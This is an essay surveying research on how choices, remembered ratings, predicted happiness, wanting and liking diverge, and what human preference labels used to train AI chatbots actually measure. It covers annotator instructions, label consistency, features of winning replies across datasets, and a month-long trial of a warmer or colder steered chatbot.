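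People seldom make this mistake when they can compare descriptions of both episodes. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who chose between written descriptions of a long and a short trial nearly always avoided the extra pain. When they judged the descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. A comparison can therefore correct the error, but only if it makes the difference in duration obvious. In a further experiment, people heard two unpleasant sounds in a row and still made the error. They preferred to repeat ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66, rather than the ten seconds at 78 alone. The pattern did not change over ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

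The experiments show that a rating made afterwards can differ from experienced utility in a predictable direction, and that a choice based on memory can differ in the same direction. A user who rates a long chatbot conversation at its end may likewise give a lot of weight to the last reply. But the episodes in these studies were short, were entirely pleasant or entirely unpleasant, and gave people nothing to do. People who have just read two written replies can also reread them, unlike an experience of cold water, so the rule may have much less influence on their ratings. When people cannot look back, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking them separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, and then combining the answers.

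### The colonoscopy trial

The cold water experiment had no lasting consequences for anyone, but *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a trial on which Kahneman worked with the physician Donald Redelmeier, tested whether a gentler ending would change what patients did years later. For a randomly chosen half of the 682 outpatients, the tip of the instrument was left in the rectum for a short time at the end of the examination. According to an earlier account of the trial by Kahneman and colleagues, this added about a minute that was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came just before. The patients did not know about the change.

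Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less bad. When patients ranked the colonoscopy among seven other unpleasant experiences, with eight as the worst, its average rank was 4.1 after the longer procedure and 4.6 after the normal one. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 50.4 per cent of all patients returned for another colonoscopy. *Memories of colonoscopy* reports that the odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer procedure, once the researchers had allowed for earlier colonoscopies, the reasons for the examination and what it had found. With about half of patients returning overall, that corresponds to roughly 54 per cent after the longer procedure and 46 per cent after the normal one. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (P = 0.038), and weaker than the evidence for the difference in ranking (P = 0.002).

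The extra minute affected these patients' pleasure, choices and welfare differently. It added discomfort but made them somewhat more willing to return. It may also have been good for them, if the repeat examinations found disease early enough to treat. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, sees a moral problem for doctors, who can improve a patient's judgement of an episode by causing more pain. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma. The patients' ratings and return visits can't settle this disagreement, because both depend on the memory that the doctor would be changing.

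### Choice and predicted happiness

In the cold water experiment, people presumably wanted as little discomfort as possible but misjudged which trial would be less uncomfortable. In other decisions, people may know which option would make them happier and still choose the other. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) looked for such decisions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* by describing pairs of options and asking people which one they would choose and which would make them happier.

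One pair was two jobs that differed only in hours and pay. The first paid 80,000 dollars a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid 140,000 dollars and allowed about 6. Other pairs offered a choice between a short commute and a low rent, or between a friend's birthday and a concert. For the students, Benjamin and colleagues based four pairs on what other students had listed as their most important recent decisions. They also included a choice between a free apple and a free orange, and expected people to choose whichever they would enjoy more.

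The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. In 83 per cent of cases, on average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier. In the telephone survey, which asked only about the two jobs, the figure was 92 per cent. The table gives some of the students' results as percentages, excluding students who expected no difference in happiness.

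| First option or second option | Same option for both questions | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| More sleep or more income | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Selective college or sociable college | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62 | 35 | 3 |

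For choices other than the fruit, the mismatches mostly go one way, so careless answers alone probably don't explain them. Careless answers should produce about as many mismatches in one direction as in the other, which is the pattern for the fruit. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when they said what they would choose than when they said what would make them happier.

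Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other things they might want, such as health, social status, their family's happiness and a sense of purpose. The students' own predicted happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in how strongly they favoured an option. The other eleven aims alone accounted for 21 per cent, and adding them to predicted happiness raised its 38 per cent to only 41. A one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 in the strength of choice, compared with 0.12 for purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for status.

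The other aims mattered more in the decisions that students thought important. Adding them raised the explained share from 24 to 37 per cent for the choice between an interest and a career, but only from 56 to 58 per cent for the choice of fruit. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, also separates aims that people pursue for the sake of happiness from those they pursue independently of it. Once the analysis controls for predicted happiness, health no longer helps to explain choice, which suggests that students valued health because they expected it to make them happy. Status still explains nearly as much as before, so students seem to have wanted it whether or not it would make them happy.

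The figure of 83 per cent depends on how much happiness people would give up by choosing the other option. In another scenario, some of the Denver patients chose between life as an artist with a lasting legacy on 40,000 dollars a year and life as a commercial artist with no legacy. When the commercial job paid 42,000 dollars, only 3 per cent chose against their predicted happiness. At 80,000 dollars, 17 per cent did, and 24 per cent did so for at least one of the salaries offered. A person whose choice matches their predicted happiness at one salary may therefore choose against it at another.

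Most respondents answered both questions, which may have affected their answers. Some may have tried to be consistent, as 20 per cent of the students said they had, while others may have assumed that two questions call for two different answers. To check, Benjamin and colleagues gave some people only one of the questions. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points in these groups, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. But the earlier version of the paper reports that the gap changed direction in three of the ten student scenarios, in one case from 20 points to −13. Some of that could be chance, because each of these groups had only about 100 students, but the results for single scenarios are less secure than the overall pattern.

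Only 7 per cent of the students said that choosing against their own happiness had been a mistake, and 23 per cent thought they would regret it. Many students explained that they were giving up some happiness for their family or for a career. These answers support Hausman's view that a preference reflects everything a person thinks relevant, not only her own good.

Nobody in these surveys received a job or went to a college, or reported how it felt afterwards. Each person predicted both their choice and their happiness at about the same time, which probably makes the two answers agree more than real choices and real feelings would. Mitrouchev thinks there is still too little evidence that decision utility and experienced utility differ. The cold water experiment is a clear but narrow case in which they do. For decisions as large as a career, Benjamin and colleagues show that people are willing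 to choose options they expect to make them less happy, but not how often they end up less happy.

### What people mean by happiness

The wording of the happiness question changed the results somewhat. In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their answers 11 per cent of the time when the question was about satisfaction with life, and 17 per cent when it was about being happier, either in life as a whole or during a typical week. People may find it easier to count purpose or family as part of being satisfied than as part of feeling happy.

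Some of the same researchers later asked survey respondents standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction, then asked which parts of life, which period and which people they had considered (Benjamin, Guzman and colleagues, *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, 2023). Respondents gave most weight to themselves and to the present, but they also considered other people and other times, so their answers can't be read as reports of their own current state alone. A student who says that a job would make her happier may therefore be counting some of her family's happiness and some of her future. Her answer would then agree with her choice more often, but it would be a less pure measure of how the job would feel.

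### Choosing the option that one expects to enjoy less

Someone who chooses a career over an interest may be deliberately sacrificing enjoyment, but that is harder to say of someone choosing a piece of chocolate. The psychologist Christopher Hsee offered people an imaginary choice between a small heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a larger one shaped like a cockroach, worth two dollars. Most chose the cockroach, but when he asked which they would enjoy more, more people picked the heart.

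Hsee and his co-authors attribute such results to a tendency they call lay rationalism. As Benjamin and colleagues describe it, people making a decision give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to things that look like good reasons, such as payoffs and attributes that come with a number. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had found something similar in a study of 66 undergraduates. More chose a higher salary at a firm where colleagues earned even more, but more said they would be happier with a lower salary at a firm where colleagues earned less still. Tversky and Griffin explain this by proposing that people look at the amount when they choose and at the contrast with others when they imagine how they will feel.

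Hsee treats these choices as mistakes, while Benjamin and colleagues point out that people may care about things other than enjoyment. A higher salary can pay for a child's education, so a person can reasonably take it and be a little less happy. Hsee's explanation is more convincing for the larger chocolate, which has hardly any use except to be eaten. But both explanations imply that "which would you choose?" and "which would you enjoy more?" can get different answers even when the person knows everything relevant about the options. In a comparison of chatbot replies, length or the number of sources could affect choice more than enjoyment, as the two dollars did.

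### Liking and wanting in the brain

Hsee's participants relied heavily on reasons when they chose. A person can also feel drawn to something without having a reason for it or expecting to enjoy it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has studied this pull in animals for several decades, distinguishes *wanting*, the pull to seek something or continue with it, from *liking*, the pleasure taken in it.

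Animals cannot report pleasure, so Berridge and his colleagues measure liking by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when sugar water reaches the tongue and gape at a bitter taste, and human babies do much the same. The researchers measure wanting by whether the animal eats, or how hard it works to get food.

Berridge and Terry Robinson review the main evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all of it in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar as much as before. In later experiments, rats received amphetamine, which raises dopamine, in one of these areas. They worked harder for sugar when they saw or heard a cue for it, but they showed no more facial signs of liking it. Those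 signs did increase when researchers injected opioids, drugs that resemble morphine, into certain spots about a cubic millimetre in size.

Wanting and liking are only partly separate. Opioids in many of the same brain areas also make animals eat more, and in ordinary life an animal mostly wants what it likes. The evidence for liking also depends on inferring pleasure from facial reactions. This inference is reasonable, since the reactions change with hunger as well as with the taste itself. Still, the loss of dopamine removed one measure and left the other intact, which would be hard to explain if both came from a single process.

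Robinson and Berridge use the difference between wanting and liking to explain addiction. On their account, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system respond more and more strongly to cues for the drug, so craving grows while pleasure stays the same or shrinks. Repeatedly reopening a chatbot may also be a sign of wanting rather than liking.

This evidence weakens Heathwood's step from attraction to liking, but it does not refute him. He identifies pleasure with wanting a sensation for its own sake while having it. Berridge's rats work for sugar they have not yet tasted, so their wanting is closer to that of the man who longs for Froot Loops before he opens the box. Heathwood could also classify the rats' wanting as wanting in the merely behavioural sense. But a craving does not feel merely behavioural to the person who has it, and Heathwood himself treats a smoker's craving as a genuine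 attraction. An addict who craves his drug while he is taking it, and gets no pleasure from it, would be a much harder case for him.

### Asking about liking and wanting separately

Researchers who study human appetite have tried to measure liking and wanting with questions. Graham Finlayson and his colleagues developed the best-known instrument, the Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire. People look at photographs of foods that differ in fat and sweetness. For each food, they mark on a line how pleasant it would be to taste some now, which counts as liking, and how much they want some now, which counts as wanting. They also see the foods in pairs and, as quickly as they can, pick the one they most want to eat. How quickly and how often they pick each food gives a second measure of wanting that does not depend on how they describe their feelings.

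Remco Havermans, in *"You Say It's Liking, I Say It's Wanting …"* (2011), doubts that such tasks separate liking from wanting in people. Someone who looks at a photograph of a cake isn't tasting it, so her answer about liking is a prediction, which she may well base on how much she wants the cake. She may also say she wants the cake simply because she expects to like it. Asking people to pick quickly between two foods does not avoid this problem, since they can pick the food they expect to taste better.

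*Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans* (Pool, Sennwald and colleagues, 2016) reviewed how researchers use "wanting" and "liking" and found that human studies often measure something different from animal studies. In the animal work, liking is a reaction to a taste in the mouth, and wanting is a pull triggered by a cue. In human studies, researchers often ask people how pleasant they expect something to be, which measures neither. A considered desire, such as wanting a salad because it is healthy, also differs from a cue-triggered pull, though people say they want something in both cases.

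People can also answer questions about liking and wanting differently even when the questions don't measure two different things. After a large lunch, a person might say that she still likes cake but doesn't want any. She may have taken the first question to be about cake in general and the second to be about now, so her answers would differ only because they refer to different times. Asking both questions about "now", as the Leeds questionnaire does, removes that explanation but also makes the questions more alike.

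Researchers can get closer to the animal experiments by giving people the food and asking how pleasant it is while they taste it. They can separately measure how hard people squeeze a handle, or how often they press a key, to get more when a cue appears. People then do not have to predict their enjoyment or say how much they want the food. Both measures are imperfect, and people may, for example, squeeze harder to please the experimenter. But if a change in hunger or in the cue alters people's effort without changing how pleasant they say the food is, this is better evidence of two processes than any two answers about a photograph.

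## Studies of what AI annotators' labels respond to

The Leeds questionnaire asks people how pleasant a food would be and how much they want it. Published instructions for AI annotators hardly ever include either question. Most ask which reply is better, and the answers depend on how annotators understand "better", the form of the question and which replies they compare.

### What the instructions ask for

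*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes part of OpenAI's instructions to labellers for judging InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and explained how to weigh them against each other. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Of the three terms, "helpful" comes closest to welfare, although it covers only the user's task. The question for borderline cases concerns choice, but in an imagined situation. OpenAI also screened applicants by comparing how they and its own researchers ranked replies by overall quality, which favoured people who already shared the researchers' standard.

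Anthropic's instructions from the same year were shorter. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies and were told that "lying isn't helpful". When their task was to provoke harmful answers, they marked the *more harmful* reply. Such a mark doesn't show that the crowdworker enjoyed the harmful reply, wanted it or was better off with it. Anthropic picked its best crowdworkers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not check whether they agreed about what was helpful.

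The newest published instructions come from academic studies, so the large companies may now ask something different. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) comes closest to asking about choice. Its 87 paid participants saw two answers to a question they had once put to ChatGPT and picked the one they would prefer to receive. A model had written both answers, but only one with access to personal details from the participant's past chats and recent life. Because the participants were rating answers to their own questions, they were more like users than annotators. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared an AI answer with one from a real discussion platform and said which they would "prefer to like or endorse". This question combines pleasure with evaluative judgement, since a student might like an answer because it amused her and endorse one because it was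 correct.

In other recent studies, annotators are told to judge only quality. Annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) choose between "A is Better" and "B is Better" based on content rather than presentation, which excludes part of what makes a reply pleasant to read. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators decide which of two research reports, taken as a whole, better satisfies the request. They consider four dimensions of quality but receive no fixed weights, because the goal is to learn how people trade the dimensions off. *PADMÉ* (2026) has the narrowest instructions, where annotators judge only one named criterion, so a conversation can win even if the system failed at the user's task.

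None of these instructions requires annotators to judge how anyone felt while reading or whether the user was better off afterwards. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many researchers deliberately leave the criteria vague, especially with expert annotators, and expect the reward model to learn them from the labels. But experts also take shortcuts, for example when judging the quality of a reply's citations, and the reward model then learns those shortcuts.

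### Whether a label records a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that before developers combine people's labels, they should find out whether the labels are preferences in the first place. Survey researchers have worried about this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds:

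- A *non-attitude* is a response from someone who has no view on the matter but has to answer.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the annotator forms on the spot, from whatever she happens to notice.
- A *measurement artefact* results from a failure of the procedure, for example when the annotator misunderstands the task or does not read the reply.
- A *genuine preference* reflects a real attitude, though possibly a weak or unsettled one.

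Four proposed tests use an annotator's consistency to help identify what her labels reflect. The first three check whether she gives the same answer when she rates an item again later, when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and when two replies swap places. The fourth compares her answers to different items that involve the same value. On a scale from 0 to 100, two scores count as consistent if they are within 15 points. A low pass rate on repeated items suggests non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences. Inconsistent labels can still be useful, because someone who picks A over B three times out of four may simply have a weak preference for A.

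Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people talk with chatbots and score the replies. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9 per cent). In their robustness check, which used far more pairs, the rate was about 55 per cent, so the true figure for PRISM is unclear.

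In 44 of the conflicting pairs, the request, reply and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which Ghafouri and colleagues call a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.

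This classification is weaker evidence than the scores. The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange, so all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. Some of the changes may also have had a reason, because PRISM participants often scored replies from several models side by side, and a plain greeting can look better next to a bad reply. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

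The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests a user might make, not of a chatbot's replies. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, an annotator's scores for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one request clearly worse, but 7.9 per cent of 392 responses rated it less harmful than the other by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these annotators may have disagreed with that researcher.

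### Removing inconsistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size

If her ratings within a theme have a variance of 300, and random sets of her ratings have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means her ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated requests.

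Annotators with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those above it. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this gap between the two halves as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

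Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. In the simulation they describe, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. With only five voters, some close verdicts could flip by chance, so inconsistency may not account for every flip.

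The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency. Suppose one annotator thinks that nearly every request about privacy is very harmful, and another thinks that some are harmful and others innocent. The second will usually have the higher ratio, even if each would repeat their own scores exactly a month later. This could partly explain why annotators with low ratios give higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), and it casts doubt on whether their ratings are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They found that age, politics, education and similar traits hardly predict the ratio, so a company could not avoid the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

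### Consistent answers to different questions

Even a perfectly consistent annotator may not be measuring what the developer has in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answer next month, under different wording, and with the replies in either order. Her labels express a genuine preference, but they measure how informative the replies are.

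Psychologists distinguish between reliability, which is how stable a measure's results are, and *construct validity*, which is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale gives very stable readings, but it does not measure height. If the three annotators compared Ruth's two replies, the one who values support might always pick the flattering reply, and the one who values practical advice might always pick the candid one. These two might agree completely about what Ruth needs and disagree only about what "helpful" means, but a developer who saw their stable disagreement might conclude that they have different values.

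To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or using differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method that identifies items people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike on the quality being measured. Both methods take more effort than repeating a few items, and they can only show how annotators understand the question, not whether an informative reply is good for the user.

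Consistency tests can also reject accurate ratings. A joke may delight a reader the first time and bore her the second, so she rates it 90 and then 40. Under the 15-point rule she is inconsistent, although both scores may accurately report her pleasure. The tests suit values and standards, which ought to be fairly stable, much better than hedonic experience, which can change while the text stays the same.

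*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants compare the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the first choices may have been close to guesses, or some people may have wanted a different answer three days later, or both.

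### What labels reward in seven datasets

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding what winning replies have in common without deciding beforehand what to look for. The researchers turn each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-describes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits pairs that the language model has not seen.

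Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the chance that a reply wins:

P(first reply wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature the first reply has, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is the S-shaped curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a score gap into a probability. A positive β means that replies with more of the feature win more often than you would expect from their length alone.

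The features predicted annotators' choices with an average score of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. The features captured 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84 per cent of what the full embeddings could predict. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices in writing, about 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one active feature of the pair, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore describe a good part of what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, though Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, where accuracy would probably have mattered more.

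The labels in some of the seven datasets come from website users rather than paid annotators. The LMArena labels are votes by visitors to the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and the Reddit data reflect forum users' preferences. The table gives some of the length-controlled results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
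| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of abstract advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
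| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

Raters favored direct, relevant answers in every dataset, but many other features that they favored in one dataset counted against a reply in another. Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to reject replies that went along with violent or illegal requests, whereas LMArena voters tended to reject refusals, including proper refusals of toxic requests. Jokes and an informal tone helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in PRISM or in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes these datasets is combining labels that people gave for different reasons.

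Some of the features look like signs of pleasure, benefit or choice, but each has other explanations. A joke or an encouraging story is presumably nice to read, but a forum user may vote for the story because she thinks it will help the person who asked, without enjoying it herself. Practical steps should be more useful than abstract advice, but they can also win because they look thorough, even if nobody could follow them. LMArena visitors write their own requests, so their votes against refusals probably show that they wanted what they had asked for.

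Sustainability has the largest negative effect in the table, probably because annotators were penalising replies for going off topic. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the requests. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves on the left or in the centre politically. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in replies to people who had asked about it.

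The method can't identify pleasure, benefit or choice directly, because all its features are properties of the text. A researcher would also have to measure annotators' pleasure to find out whether they prefer encouragement because it pleases them, just as nobody could tell Helen from Tom by their labels alone. Labels can also reflect only what differs between the two replies. If both of Ruth's replies had flattered her, no number of labels on that pair could have shown whether annotators prefer candour. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment's replies came from one model asked for diverse values, and differed more in content.

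### Beliefs about the system and the form of the question

Labels can also change when the options stay the same. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing the groups, analysed the answers of 138.

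Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. When each person in the crash group is paired with each person in the safe group, the crash viewer gave the more cautious answers more often than the safe viewer did, by a margin of 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. It is also possible that the crash made people more nervous about driving in general, although when Dandekar and colleagues asked what the car still needed to learn, people who had seen the crash expressed more concern about its abilities.

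This study does not show the same effect for chatbot replies, but it could arise there too. An annotator who thinks that a chatbot often gets medical facts wrong may prefer a reply that sends the user to a doctor, while one who trusts it may prefer a direct answer. Both could want the same thing for the user, in which case their labels would differ because of their beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy, not their views of welfare.

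Labels also depend on the form of the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B yet give B a higher number. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found similar conflicts between scores and comparisons of AI replies. When annotators compared two replies, their explanations focused on the differences, such as the rejected reply being "a bit unnatural". When they scored a reply alone, they sometimes marked it down heavily for being dense or not following the instructions. The study attributes the conflict to annotators applying different criteria in the two formats, a pattern that carelessness alone would not explain.

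Annotators tend to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them one at a time. Scores also depend on personal habit. One annotator used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 for 10 per cent of items, and another used them for 81 per cent. The higher agreement for comparisons is a form of reliability, though, so it does not show that they measure pleasure better.

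Asking about each quality separately may not solve these problems, because annotators have trouble keeping qualities apart. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by including replies that a model had written to a different request. These should lose marks for relevance but not for fluency or detail, yet annotators tended to mark them down on all three, perhaps because a bad overall impression affected every rating. The study also found that factual errors had little effect on overall scores. It suggests that precise instructions, examples and training could partly correct the problem. Annotators can check both fluency and relevance on the page, so if they struggle to separate those, they may find it even harder to separate how pleasant a reply was from how good it is for someone else.

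### What paid labels can show about pleasure and welfare

A label from a competent annotator who follows clear instructions is good evidence of the quality the annotator was asked to rate. Sometimes the label is also evidence about welfare, as when an annotator marks a reply down for giving a dangerous dose of a medicine. The evidence about welfare is weaker when the benefit depends on facts only the user knows, as it does for Ruth.

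Paid labels are weaker evidence of pleasure. If researchers asked an annotator how much she enjoyed reading each reply, her answer would be reasonable evidence of her own pleasure. It would also be some evidence of the user's pleasure in a joke or a soothing voice, which many people enjoy alike, but very little evidence of the user's pleasure in being flattered.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested how well general standards of quality predict what users themselves prefer. It gave existing reward models the participants' questions and personal details, and tested them on 291 pairs of answers where the participant had called one much better. The reward models picked the participant's favourite 58.8 per cent of the time on average, and a language model acting as judge did so 59.6 per cent of the time. Both figures were close to what one would get by always guessing the more common preference.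 The models also chose the personalised answer much more often than the participants did. When the model writing the answers was told to use personal details wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised answer in 34.6 per cent of comparisons and the impersonal one in 49.3 per cent.

This was a hard test because the researchers had selected questions where personal details made a large difference to the answer. The judges were also models, and a human annotator might have done better with the same information. But annotators who rate a stranger's chat normally see only the conversation, without the personal details these models had.

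## Trials and feedback records from people using AI

Users know things about their own lives that annotators don't, so their ratings might be better evidence of what pleases them or does them good. To test this, researchers need to measure pleasure, choice or welfare separately from the ratings, preferably in the same people. The preprint *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing so.

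### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The relationship-avoiding versions were formal and impersonal.

To control this behaviour, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. If h stands for the numbers at one layer of the model and v for the vector, the altered numbers are

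h + λv.

Raising λ makes the replies more relationship-seeking, lowering it below zero makes them less so, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Kirk and colleagues used five values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. Users can override this steering less easily than a written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style, models given only an instruction shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

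The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Random assignment determined which version of the model each person used, whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

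The table compares participants whose λ was above zero with those whose λ was below zero. Differences are in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | How participants reported it | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | After each conversation, from "boring" to "engaging" | +7.4 |
| Likeability | After each conversation, from "dislike" to "like" | +5.4 |
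| Helpfulness | After each conversation, from "unhelpful" to "helpful" | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Pleasantness of mood | Before and after each conversation | +2.5 |
| Separation distress | Weekly, sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Future AI companionship | At the end, likelihood of seeking it | +5.8 |
| Saying goodbye to the AI | At the end, by staying to do it | Not significant |
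| Emotional health | Before and after the month, mainly questions on depression, anxiety and wellbeing | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | Before and after the month, questions on loneliness and social ties | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Participants found warmer models more engaging and likeable but no more helpful. A developer who asked users how engaging a reply was would therefore train a warmer model than one who asked how helpful it was, even with the same users and conversations. But ratings peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

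The effect on engagingness also shrank with time. Participants rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. The evidence supports this, but a developer who used ratings from the twentieth session would still favour the warmer versions on average.

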